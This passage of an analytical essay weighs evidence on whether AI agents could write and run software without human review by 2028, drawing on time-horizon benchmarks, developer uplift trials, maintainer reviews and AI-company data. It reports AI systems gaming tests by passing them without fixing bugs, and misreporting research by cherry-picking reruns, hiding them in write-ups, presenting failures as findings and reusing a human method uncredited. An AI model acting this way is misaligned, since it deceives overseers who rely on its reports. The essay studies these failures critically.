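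Progress had sped up on all of them except WeirdML. The best fit for the other three was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, and one for earlier models. The line for reasoning models was two to three times as steep. If this is right, progress changed pace once, in 2024, and has been steady since. But several curves that keep accelerating fit nearly as well, so Epoch AI couldn't settle on a growth rate. The choice of fit makes a very large difference by the end of 2028, because the fastest of the eight, like the curve titotal criticised, becomes infinite at a finite date.

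WeirdML gives a model only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools. Companies haven't concentrated on that kind of work, which may explain why progress on WeirdML stayed steady, although there was little data from before reasoning models. The three measures that accelerated cover mainly programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. Such tasks suit reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding it when it succeeds. Work that is harder to check may not have sped up as much.

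Reinforcement learning also gives a reason to expect a slowdown. *METR Time Horizons*, a forum post about the January figures, noted that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, compared with about threefold before 2024. It predicted a slower pace again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable fraction of spending on computing power. A company can multiply a small part of its budget much faster than the whole. Doubling every 3.6 months is still tenfold a year, so there was no sign of the slowdown by November. It could still come before the end of 2028, in which case the table's figure of 430 hours would be more accurate than its 4,000.

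Recent models have exceeded the slow trend, though. Malo and colleagues fitted a line to leading models released before February 2025 and compared its predictions with the next eight leading models. All eight had longer horizons than predicted, by a median factor of 3.6. If horizons double every seven months, a forecast too low by that factor is about 13 months late. This is good evidence that the old trend was too slow, but weaker evidence that the faster one will continue, because successive models share methods and METR tested them on many of the same tasks.

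Nguyen and Fithian question whether equal steps on METR's scale represent equal progress. METR assumes that making a task ten times as long adds the same difficulty for AI, whatever the task's original length. They instead estimated difficulty from the data and found that it hardly changed between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks. A model therefore needed much less improvement to go from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one than to go from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Their version predicted results on unseen tasks better than METR's.

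For the strongest models their estimates nearly coincide with METR's, so this changes the interpretation of past growth more than the current figure. The implications for 2028 are harder to judge because their data stopped at 30 hours, and they warn that longer tasks could contain another flat stretch or a steep one. If tasks of 100 to 1,000 hours are hardly more difficult for AI than tasks of 40 hours, horizons could jump within months. If they are much more difficult, for instance because early mistakes build up, horizons could double more slowly even if models keep improving at the same pace.

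The estimates of how long tasks take people may also be a weakness. METR's analysis in March found that one person's time is usually within about a factor of three of a task's true length, and an expert's estimate within a factor of four. METR thinks this noise has probably made it overestimate the lengths of the longest tasks. It estimates that correcting for the noise might reduce the best models' 50% horizons by about 30%, though the reduction could be anywhere from zero to 60%.

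METR also leaves out people who tried a task and failed. ErnestScribbler's *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (2026) accounts for those failures and finds horizons 28–47% longer, because a task that some experts fail is harder than it appears from the times of those who succeed. That adjustment and METR's 30% reduction would roughly cancel out. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between two people could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the check.

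At 3.6 months per doubling, a horizon that is wrong by a factor of 2.3 shifts every forecast date by about four months. A 10% error in the doubling time changes the forecast of 4,000 hours to as little as 2,700 or as much as 6,800. Both effects are smaller than the difference between the 3.6-month and seven-month trends. The check lacked the data to test for one possible bias. If METR assigned its best people to the hardest tasks, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, and the real growth would be faster than METR reports.

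### What the tasks leave out

Transformer's *Against the METR graph* first objects that the tasks are unrealistic. METR largely agrees. Its tasks are self-contained and precisely described to be fair to both people and agents, which makes them less messy than most paid work. METR therefore rejects the idea that an eight-hour horizon would let AI automate every job.

METR's tasks require very little background knowledge. METR compares the people it times to a new employee or a freelancer who has never seen the project. In the voucher example, an engineer who has looked after the checkout for years might fix the bug in half an hour, while a newcomer might need a day to find the right file. A 40-hour horizon therefore corresponds to less than a week of an experienced engineer's work on familiar code. To match that engineer, the agent would need the same unwritten knowledge.

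In a benchmark task, someone has also already decided what counts as success, so the agent doesn't have to ask whether the voucher should apply abroad or settle a disagreement between the finance and marketing teams. METR found that agents do worse on messier tasks, and that their success rate drops substantially when scoring is based on the whole result instead of an automatic test. Other engineers may still reject a fix that passes every test.

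Running software without people also requires knowing when something has gone wrong. METR uses a program to check whether each attempt succeeded, and a failed attempt harms nobody, but there is no such program after a real release. If the voucher fix passes the shop's tests but blocks orders from one country, the agent has to notice this from falling sales or a customer's complaint, then undo the change or call for help. The time horizon doesn't measure whether an agent recognises its failures, yet an agent that succeeds 80% of the time and does recognise them may be safer to leave alone than one that succeeds 95% of the time and always reports success.

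METR answers doubts about other kinds of work mainly by pointing to similar exponential trends it has found in several fields outside software, although the horizons themselves differ. It expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to vary by several orders of magnitude, which would fit the much shorter horizons Naam found in AI companies' internal data. If cloud operation had the same doubling time but a horizon one hundredth as long, it would be about two years behind at 3.6 months per doubling and nearly four years behind at seven months. With a two-year lag, the accelerated case could hold for the most advanced companies only if horizons were already long enough by the end of 2026, which few people would argue.

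The November update included tasks meant to measure some of the missing skills. In one, models designed new tests of AI, but METR's researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which cites an article in MIT Technology Review. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. Neither task closely resembles operating software, but designing a good test and reviewing a release both involve deciding what matters and what could go wrong.

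These results may soon improve. A year ago METR rated models "clearly below the bar" at designing tests, but it now rates newer ones, such as Claude Opus 5.5, "borderline above the bar". Faisal, however, reports that no model cleared the bar on judgement-heavy work. None of the designs was useful, so METR's bar is presumably lower than what it would want from a colleague. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist who is often sceptical of claims about AI, welcomed the more creative tests and wasn't surprised that models did worse on open-ended work.

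Two ratings don't give a doubling time, though a supporter of the accelerated case could reasonably argue that moving from clearly below to borderline in a year is fast. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on tasks like these to remain difficult to establish. So far there is no trend to extend to 2028 for the skills that would let a company drop its last human approval.

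## Experiments with developers and with agents on real work

Some researchers have tested AI on work that somebody needed done anyway, which makes the results less artificial than benchmark scores. They either time people using AI, or let an agent do the job alone and ask an experienced person whether the result is good enough to use. Timing people directly measures uplift, one of the main inputs to the AI Futures Project's forecasts. Judging an agent's finished work comes closer to showing whether a company could stop checking agents' work.

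### Timing developers with and without AI

METR ran the best-known trial from February to June 2025, with 16 experienced developers from major open-source projects. The developers chose 246 tasks from their own to-do lists, mostly an hour or two long, and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. If the developers had decided for themselves, they would have used AI where it suited the task, and it would have looked more helpful than it was.

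Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a 95% confidence interval from 2% to 39%, according to a later update by METR (2026). That is an uplift of about 0.84x (1 ÷ 1.19). The developers overestimated AI's effect on their time by about 40 percentage points on average, according to METR, so they presumably thought it was making them roughly 20% faster.

The slowdown is now mostly of historical interest, because the tools date from early 2025. It was also never strong evidence about developers in general, because these developers knew their projects well and an assistant probably had less to offer them than it would a newcomer. *Modelling variation in the METR uplift study* reanalyses the result, assuming that trials of AI vary as much as trials in medicine and economics do. On that assumption, a repeat with the same tools could have found anything from 55% less time with AI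 to 193% more. The finding about self-reports is more reliable, because METR compared what the developers believed with their own measured times.

### Developers who won't work without AI

METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones, who submitted more than 800 tasks. The returning developers took 18% less time when they could use AI, an uplift of 1.22x, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more time. The new developers took 4% less time, an uplift of 1.04x, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Both intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference to either group.

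By then a growing number of developers didn't want to do half their work without AI, so they stayed out of the trial. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably discouraged some developers too. Of the developers METR surveyed, 30% to 50% said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI but 20 hours without it.

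Holding back even one such job can hide most of the benefit. Suppose a developer has nine two-hour tasks on which AI saves 10% of the time, and one job that takes 20 hours without AI and 2 with it. All ten take 38 hours without AI and 18.2 with it, an uplift of 2.1x. If the developer submits only the nine short tasks, METR measures 18 hours without AI and 16.2 with it, an uplift of 1.1x.

Some developers also left tasks unfinished when they couldn't use AI, and one finished none of those tasks. If they gave up on the slowest ones, the tasks they finished would make working without AI look faster than it was. Others ran several agents at once or did something else while an agent worked, so they couldn't say how long a task had taken.

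METR thinks its estimates are probably lower bounds and calls the data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change since early 2025. In its *Progress Report* (2026), it made the stronger claim that newer models seem to cause "material acceleration". That conclusion is plausible, but it depends at least as much on interviews and the developers' refusals as on the measured times.

The data provide some support for METR's explanation. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) estimated a speedup of 6% over all tasks and 12% on those that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The developers made these predictions before they knew whether they could use AI, so they had some idea of where it would help. The developer who gained most was 25% faster. These effects are small, so the true uplift could be 2x or more only if the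 withheld tasks were very different from the submitted ones. Some of them were, such as the 20-hour jobs that one developer avoided.

The uplift method's two lowest starting points come from this trial. If the trial's estimates are lower bounds, the 2029 and 2030 dates for the Automated Coder based on those starting points are probably too late. Those dates also treat results from late-2025 tools as if they applied to August 2026.

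### Self-reported speed and value

Surveys don't require anyone to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR asked 349 technical workers, including engineers, researchers and founders, how much AI was helping them. The median answer was 3x for speed. For the increase in the value of their work, which METR asked about in three ways, the medians ranged from 1.4x to 2x.

Speed can rise much more than value because people use AI for tasks they would otherwise have skipped. METR gives the example of a researcher who builds an interactive dashboard for their data. If this takes one hour instead of ten, the researcher has worked ten times as fast on something that hardly matters to the project. A company that asks its engineers only about speed will therefore tend to overestimate the value of AI.

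Even the answers about value may be too high. METR's own staff, who know about the 2025 result, gave the lowest answers. Seven people claimed at least 10x on two or more of the value questions. METR could check public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed responded, and enthusiasts may have been more likely to do so. However, the median respondent said they would give up 29% of their salary to keep AI tools for a month. METR considers this weak evidence, but it is consistent with developers turning down paid work in the trial.

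The same respondents put their uplift in value at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and they expected 2.5x by March 2027. The uplift method gives two different forecasts from these figures. Uplift minus 1 grew from 0.3 to 1 in the first year, doubling about every 7 months. At that rate, uplift would reach Kokotajlo's target of 20x in August 2028. But the respondents expected uplift minus 1 to grow only from 1 to 1.5 in the second year. Doubling at that rate, about every 20 months, would delay the target until mid-2033.

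Neither date deserves much confidence. Value covers a person's whole job, while Kokotajlo's target covers coding. The 1.3x is also an estimate people made from memory, about the same months in which METR's trial measured a slowdown, though among different people. If the true uplift was 0.84x then, uplift minus 1 was negative and the method can't produce a doubling time.

### Comparing one model with another

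METR's latest design avoids the problem of refusals by letting everyone use AI. In the pilot in *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), every participant had to make the same fine-tuning script (a program that gives an existing AI model extra training) run faster. METR randomly assigned each participant to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active work. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to reach the result that people with Opus 4.6 reached in eight, a speedup of 1.8x.

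This 1.8x is on top of any speedup Opus 4.6 already provided. If Opus 4.6 made people 1.5x as fast as they would have been without AI, Fable 5 made them 2.7x as fast. Uplift minus 1 then grew from 0.5 to 1.7, or by almost 1.8 doublings. Fable 5 was in use by July, at most about five months after Opus 4.6, so each doubling took less than three months. If Opus 4.6 already made people 4x as fast, each doubling took just under five months. Kokotajlo assumed five months, so growth on this task was at least as fast as he expected.

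But METR chose a task that suits AI. An agent can measure a script's running time after every change, and nobody has to decide what a good result would look like. The pilot also covers only one task, and METR published it as a research note, which gets less review than its papers. The gain will probably be smaller on work where people spend much of their time finding out what a customer wants.

Fixed tasks could still be used for regular measurement. *We need to get serious about uplift studies* proposes giving engineers about 50 tasks, each taking roughly an hour with AI, whenever a new model comes out. This would cost around $10,000 per model, and perhaps ten times as much in expert fields such as AI research. The time each task takes without AI would be estimated, for example at 80 hours for a basic JavaScript interpreter. Like METR's estimated task lengths, these estimates could be far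 off without distorting the growth rate much.

METR has also analyzed 5,305 transcripts of its staff's Claude Code sessions, but it uses this method only to set an upper limit on the gains.

The results so far, converted to uplift, are:

| Evidence | AI tools | Compared with | Uplift (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's first trial | Early 2025 | No AI | 0.84x (0.72x to 0.98x) |
| Second trial, new developers | Late 2025 | No AI | 1.04x (0.92x to 1.2x) |
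| Second trial, returning developers | Late 2025 | No AI | 1.22x (0.92x to 1.6x) |
| METR's survey, value of work | March 2026 | No AI, by people's own estimate | 1.4x to 2x |
| METR's survey, speed | March 2026 | No AI, by people's own estimate | 3x |
| METR's pilot | Fable 5 | Opus 4.6 | 1.8x |

The rows compare different things, so the last column doesn't show a trend. Together, though, the results make it unlikely that AI still slows experienced developers down. They are consistent with Kokotajlo's estimate of a 2x uplift for coding in mid-2026, but also with an uplift of 1.5x.

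### Code that passes the tests and still isn't good enough

An agent working alone may finish quickly and produce something nobody wants. SWE-bench Verified counts a problem as solved if the agent's change passes the project's automated tests. To check how much passing means, METR turned to maintainers, the people who decide which changes such projects accept. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* reports that four maintainers of scikit-learn, Sphinx and pytest, three widely used Python projects, reviewed 296 AI-written changes. METR mixed in changes written by people, without telling the reviewers which were which, to see how strict they normally were.

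After adjusting for inconsistency in maintainers' decisions, METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that they would have rejected about half of the AI-written changes that passed the tests. LeadDev puts the share between half and two-thirds for individual models. An agent that scored 80% on the benchmark might therefore have produced an acceptable fix for only about 40% of the problems.

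Some rejections, such as those over confusing names, would matter less if people stopped reading code. But according to The Decoder, many of the changes didn't work because the agent had satisfied the tests without fixing the underlying problem. In the voucher example, an agent might preserve the voucher for the one address change that the tests cover and leave the bug for every other address. That change would pass the tests, so no automated release system would stop it.

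METR warns against treating the result as a limit on what agents can do. The agents dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, and newer ones would probably do better. Each also had only one attempt, while a human contributor would get comments and try again. But a company that wants to release code without human approval would have no human reviewer to write those comments, so it would need a second AI that notices the same faults as a maintainer.

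### Epoch AI tries to automate its own office

In October, Epoch AI gave six models 11 tasks from its own work, ranging from designing graphics to drafting short research articles (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). It graded each result against the requirements it would apply to an employee's work. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*). Epoch would have rejected each of their results or sent it back for changes.

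The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that called for judgement. Fable 5.1 put too much information into a chart, despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style. GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment in which it gave other models too little room to answer, so 22% of the runs returned nothing. It then presented these failures as a key finding about the models.

That second mistake is worrying if agents are to look after live systems. If an agent changed a setting, saw orders fail and concluded that customers had lost interest, it would leave the shop broken. On-call engineers spend much of their time working out whether a fault is in the system or in how they measure it.

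In November, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six newer models, including the two that lead the Epoch Capabilities Index. None met the standard for an employee. The choice of tasks partly explains this result. Epoch had already removed a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually do it at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. If Epoch keeps removing the tasks that AI masters, models will keep failing the test even as they take over more of the office's work.

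It's also hard to tell from a score of 65% how far away full automation is. Suppose a task has ten requirements and a model meets each one independently 65% of the time. It would meet all ten in about 1% of attempts. At 95% per requirement, that would rise to 60% of attempts, and at 99%, to 90%. Real requirements aren't independent, but the pattern probably holds. A model could improve for a long time without finishing anything that Epoch would accept unchanged, and then quickly become able to complete many tasks.

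### Research without an answer key

Two experiments this year tested whether agents could do AI research that has no ready-made solution. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026), written for Epoch, describes how GPT-5.6 Sol and Fable 5 tried to invent a better way of training a model that had already learned from large amounts of text. Each agent had 3,000 hours of graphics-processor time and no internet access. Epoch compared their results with those of Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, a method people recently invented in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither agent had seen the paper that describes this method.

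Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's improvement, or 15% after Epoch accounted for how much it slowed training. Even that improvement seems to have come from copying older techniques. Fable 5's method didn't help.

Both agents made their results look better than they were by repeating nearly identical training runs and keeping the ones that happened to score well. Even a useless method can seem to work this way, because the best of ten runs will, on average, score about 1.5 standard deviations above the method's true average. In its own notes, Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints" (saved versions of the model). It mentioned them only in passing in its write-up, and Sol didn't mention its own.

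Epoch then tried GPT-6 Astra and Fable 5.1, which had probably seen the paper in training. Astra got the best score by partly rebuilding the human method without crediting it. Fable 5.1 tried to implement the method but gave up after several bad results. Neither matched the original, so coming up with the idea wasn't the only obstacle.

Prime Intellect, an AI company, saw something similar in its own autonomous research runs. The models differed a lot in which experiments they chose and how they interpreted noisy results, but none found a fundamentally new method.

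*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) tested agents on the central questions of two papers that had been submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, but were not yet public. The agents had six days and thousands of dollars' worth of computing power. They did all the engineering without help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The researchers who wrote the original papers graded the agents' papers and rejected both.

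Authors know their own question better than other reviewers do, but they may favour their own way of answering it. MINT Lab's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026) reports that the team guarded against hindsight by recording its predictions before the runs. The same project had earlier published an agent-built app on the App Store.

These two studies weaken the accelerated case less than the discouraging headlines about them might suggest. The Automated Coder only has to do the coding, which needed no human help in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment. Ordinary software also rarely requires a new scientific idea. The agents' misleading reporting does weaken the case, because a company can't drop human review if it has to recheck everything an agent tells it.

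### How long a failure stays informative

All the failures above came from models that have been replaced or soon will be. Supporters of the accelerated case also expected agents to fail tests like Epoch's in 2026, so the failures alone do little to show which of the two cases is right. How quickly newer models stop failing in these ways is more useful evidence.

The Remote Labor Index has run long enough to give a rough idea of how fast agents are improving. It consists of freelance projects that people did for pay, and human judges decide whether an agent's version is at least as good as the person's. The best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects when the index came out. Less than eight months later, Fable 5 succeeded on 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*.

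The odds of success therefore rose from about 1 to 39 to about 1 to 5, a factor of 7.3. If they grew by the same factor every eight months from mid-2026, the success rate would be 58% in early 2027, 91% in late 2027 and almost 99% by mid-2028. That would fit the accelerated case very well. But the projection rests on only two data points, and part of the gain came from better software around the models. The last few projects may also be the hardest, for example because the client's instructions are vague, in which case progress would slow before reaching 99%.

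Epoch's results don't yet provide a comparable trend, because its earlier attempt used a different set of tasks. In that attempt, in February, Epoch researcher Anson Ho tried to automate his own job, and AI failed every task. Ho expected AI to manage those tasks by the end of the decade.

### From a faster person to nobody

Speed trials measure how much of a person's time a task still takes. They can't show directly that the person is unnecessary, because every trial includes one. At an uplift of 1.8x, a developer spends about four and a half hours on what used to be an eight-hour job, which leaves time to read all the code. At 20x, the developer spends 24 minutes, which is too little to review a day's worth of code carefully. An accurate measurement of 20x on ordinary work would therefore mean that people had already stopped checking most of the code. Current results are far below 20x, though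 large rewrites by agents suggest that some projects could come close.

Whether a company should stop reviewing agents' changes depends on how much a mistake costs. Suppose a review costs $50 of an engineer's time and a bad change to the checkout costs $5,000 in lost orders. Review is worth paying for if more than one review in a hundred catches a bad change. For an internal tool where a bad change costs $100, more than one review in two would have to catch one. A company using agents like those whose work METR's maintainers reviewed could perhaps have skipped review on the internal tool, but not on the checkout.

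A company could measure this directly by releasing a random half of its low-risk, agent-written changes without human review and comparing how many changes in each half it later had to undo. If it had to undo 1% of reviewed changes, it would need about 2,300 changes in each half to have a good chance of detecting that skipping review doubled the rate. A large software company could collect that many in weeks. Such a trial would provide better evidence on the fourth milestone than another measurement of developers' speed. It would suit AI companies best because they write much of their code with agents and set their own rules for releasing it.

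## Records from inside the AI companies

If any company builds and runs software without people by the end of 2028, the first will probably be an AI company, because AI companies have early access to new models and can set their own approval rules. This year Anthropic, OpenAI and Google have all published figures on how their staff use agents, and METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic from the inside.

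Few other companies work like this. By mid-August the median researcher at OpenAI was using more than $600 of AI a day at list prices. In November OpenAI put the figure at $2,400, which comes to more than half a million dollars over a working year. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that some researchers use up to $23,000 a day. OpenAI pays only for the computing, but a bank would have to pay list prices. A failed experiment at OpenAI also does less harm than a failed payment at a bank. The records are therefore better evidence of what is possible with a huge supply of AI than of what a typical company will do.

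### Anthropic's code

In May 2026 Claude wrote more than 80% of the code that Anthropic merged, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The share was in the low single digits before Claude Code came out in February 2025. The true share is probably higher, because Anthropic counts only the lines it can trace to Claude, which misses some, and the remaining lines include code that other programs generated automatically. The company's leaders have estimated 90% or more, but their estimate includes scripts and experiments that never reach production.

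The typical engineer was also merging eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, an increase Anthropic calls "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain". Taken literally, this figure and the share of code traced to Claude imply that the remaining fifth is 1.6 times as much code per engineer as the total in 2024 (0.2 × 8). Much of that fifth may not be human work, but a share of lines is a poor measure of how much people still do, because their share can fall while the amount they write rises. It also leaves out who decided what to build, who checked the result and whether anyone needed it.

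Kwa estimated the true gain with a standard economic formula. Suppose coding used to take half of a researcher's time and AI does nothing for the other half. If the two halves are equally important, the uplift for the whole job is the square root of the increase in code:

uplift = 8^0.5 = 2.8

The uplift estimate hardly changes if extra code is a better or worse substitute for other work, but it falls more if the new code is longer than it needs to be. In METR's first trial, developers wrote roughly 1.8 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is padded by that much, the real increase is about 4.4-fold and the uplift is about 2x, compared with Kwa's central estimate of 2.5x.

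Some of the extra code is also work that nobody would have paid a person to do. In April, Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought a person would have needed four years to do this. Anthropic got a more reliable system but didn't save four years of salary, because it would never have given anyone the job.

Anthropic says Claude now reviews proposed code changes before they merge. When the company tested this on old changes, Claude caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on claude.ai. Anthropic's engineers had let all of those bugs through, so the AI reviewer adds something to human review. But the test didn't count the bugs that people catch and Claude misses, and a company would need that number before it dropped its human reviewers.

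Anthropic says human review has become a bottleneck. An engineer who spent an hour a day reading colleagues' code in 2024 would need eight hours to read eight times as much at the same speed. Engineers who still spend an hour must be skimming most of the code or trusting Claude's review. Close human review of every line may therefore already be ending at Anthropic, even if a person still approves each change.

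Agents have taken on some operations work there too. When a routine upgrade started crashing tens of thousands of training jobs, an engineer gave Claude access to the system with very little explanation. Claude found the faulty setting and confirmed a fix in about two hours, which would normally take two to three days. This is a single example that the company chose to publish, and a person noticed the problem and assigned it to Claude.

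Choosing what to do next is harder to hand over to AI. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn and asked its models what they would have done instead. Another copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's choice 64% of the time. At 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, the judging copy preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time. On these figures, Mythos Preview would choose better than the researcher more than half the time only if over two thirds of the researcher's decisions were wrong turns.

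### What the staff say about their own speed

Anthropic's staff report much larger gains than Kwa calculates. Todd says in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that the median researcher claimed a 2x uplift from Claude Opus 4.6 in February. In March the company asked 130 people in its research teams how much more they produced with Mythos Preview than they would without AI, on projects they would have done anyway. The median answer was 4x. Cotra (2026) says in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that staff were informally reporting about 12x by the autumn.

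From March to October, uplift minus 1 rose from 3 to 11, doubling roughly every 3.7 months, which is faster than the five-month doubling time Kokotajlo assumed in August. But the March figure came from a poll and the October figure from informal remarks, so the two are only roughly comparable.

The level of uplift is also doubtful. Anthropic itself expects that the true uplift in March was somewhat below 4x. METR (2026) criticised the small sample, coarse questions and framing of an earlier staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report. Redwood Research would prefer an outside party to question people who understand exactly what "uplift" means, even if they weren't a representative sample. That seems sensible, because a researcher who thinks the question is about typing speed could honestly answer 12x.

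Another survey was about replacing people rather than speeding up their work. Todd reports that one of 18 researchers thought Mythos Preview could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four more thought it had a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it. Anthropic suspected that these numbers would fall if it discussed the answers with the researchers.

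### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR's assessment relies less on opinion. Between 12 August and 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff studied internal company data on benchmarks, computing power, headcount and AI use, and interviewed about 15 company employees. METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of AI for the work, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

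On 5 November, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast was also plausible.

The main public evidence is Anthropic's own version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny reports that other ways of analysing the scores give ratios from 1.1 to 2.9. The ratio is 1.4 when models from all developers are included. METR says this figure may be lower because Anthropic's older scores were too low, which would exaggerate its recent progress, or because the company tunes its models to benchmarks less than its competitors do.

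Including unreleased models changes the result a lot. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the released models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no other change of pace. The unreleased models make that hard to believe. But dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew the chart and found that a jump followed by progress at 1.6 to 1.7 times the old pace also fits well. Whether the pace also rose matters for 2028, because a jump might come from one unusually large model and never happen again, whereas the gains from a faster pace add up every month.

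METR guesses that perhaps 80% of the current acceleration is due to AI. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident faster growth in training compute isn't the cause, but thinks factors other than AI probably mattered more in late 2025. Hiring may have been one of those factors. Two of the 11 researchers METR quotes mentioned it, and one called it the biggest factor, according to dprkay.

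OpenAI's record shows how easy it is to credit AI with work that people did. On 24 November METR published an analysis of an acceleration in OpenAI's training results. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that two years of ordinary human research and a delayed increase in the size of training runs could explain most of the acceleration. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but thinks any explanation involving AI should have to explain the acceleration better.

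Outsiders can't check the 80% figure, because Anthropic removed METR's reasons for it. The company could redact anything that wasn't public, and it withheld most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping competitors. METR could say publicly that evidence had been withheld. It also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so even the full report might not settle the question.

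There are still reasons to take the conclusion seriously. METR's team had not expected a substantial acceleration, according to Mowshowitz, which makes its finding more convincing than if it had confirmed the team's expectations. Anthropic had also been more cautious in public than in private. In August it reported publicly that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) says that the private version of that report called it plausible that the speedup already exceeded a factor of two, and that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of its leading indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) says that the mid-July models may already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

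### Does twice the progress need ten times the speed?

The AI Futures Project brought its forecasts forward after this assessment. Cotra, who works at METR but wasn't involved and saw only the public version, drew a conclusion that bears more closely on engineers' daily work. If AI has doubled the pace of progress, it must have made researchers roughly ten times as fast. The argument has three steps:

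1. Progress comes from better algorithms and from more training compute. If training compute grows no faster than before, algorithms have to supply the whole acceleration. If they used to provide half of all progress, they must now improve 3x as fast to double the total. If they provided two thirds, 2.5x is enough. She uses a range of 2x to 3x, because both the acceleration and AI's part in it are uncertain.
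2. Better algorithms come from researchers' work and from computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter about equally, so progress rises with the square root of researchers' speed. Improving algorithms 2x as fast then takes researchers who work 4x as fast, and 3x takes 9x.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. After several months of it, researchers need more than the original 4x to 9x just to keep up the new pace, and she guesses about 10x.

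She uses 10x to mean that each researcher gets ten days' work done in a day. Hiring nine more people per researcher wouldn't have the same effect, because they would have to divide the work and coordinate. She finds it striking that the staff's own estimate of 12x is so close.

Her result is sensitive to the starting figure. The next table applies the first two steps to lower estimates of how much AI has sped up overall progress, again assuming that algorithms previously accounted for half to two thirds of that progress.

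| Speedup of overall progress due to AI | Algorithms | Researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 2x, the whole of METR's main estimate | 2.5x to 3x | 6x to 9x |
| 1.8x, if AI caused 80% of a doubling | 2.2x to 2.6x | 5x to 7x |
| 1.3x, if AI caused 80% of the 1.4x found across all developers | 1.5x to 1.6x | 2x to 3x |

The 1.8x in the middle row is slightly above the AI Futures Project's 1.7x because the calculation here adds AI's share of the speedup instead of compounding it. The bottom row matches Kwa's 2.5x, although that estimate is for the spring. The results also depend on the formula. Kwa uses Ryan Greenblatt's, which applies directly to overall progress and gives researchers' work slightly more weight than computing power. Under that formula, doubling progress requires researchers to work about 3.5x as fast.

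If researchers were ten times as fast, AI would already have taken over far more than coding. When coding is half of the job, making it instant only doubles a researcher's speed. To do the same mix of work in a tenth of the time, researchers would also need AI to cut the time they spend on thinking, planning and discussion by at least four fifths. Even if coding took up all of the remaining time, it would be 5x faster, well above the 2x that Kokotajlo assumed in August. The Automated Coder would then be close, at least at Anthropic.

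### What OpenAI's agents finish alone

OpenAI's figures suggest that agents still need a lot of help. In October, its agents completed without human intervention 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, OpenAI reported in November. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026).

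If people still spent as long as before on the other 54% of the shorter tasks, agents would make them about 1.9x as fast on the shorter tasks overall (1 ÷ 0.54). To reach 10x, people would have to finish that 54% in less than a fifth of the old time. That is possible when an agent needs only one correction, but it seems unlikely when the agent has misunderstood the job. OpenAI and Anthropic may also be at different stages.

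The tasks are whatever researchers chose to give their agents. In September OpenAI explained that another AI system reads the sessions and judges whether the agent succeeded. The company leaves out sessions with an unclear outcome and sorts the rest by its estimate of how long a person would have taken, without timing anyone. The November figures also use estimated human effort, and presumably a similar AI judge.

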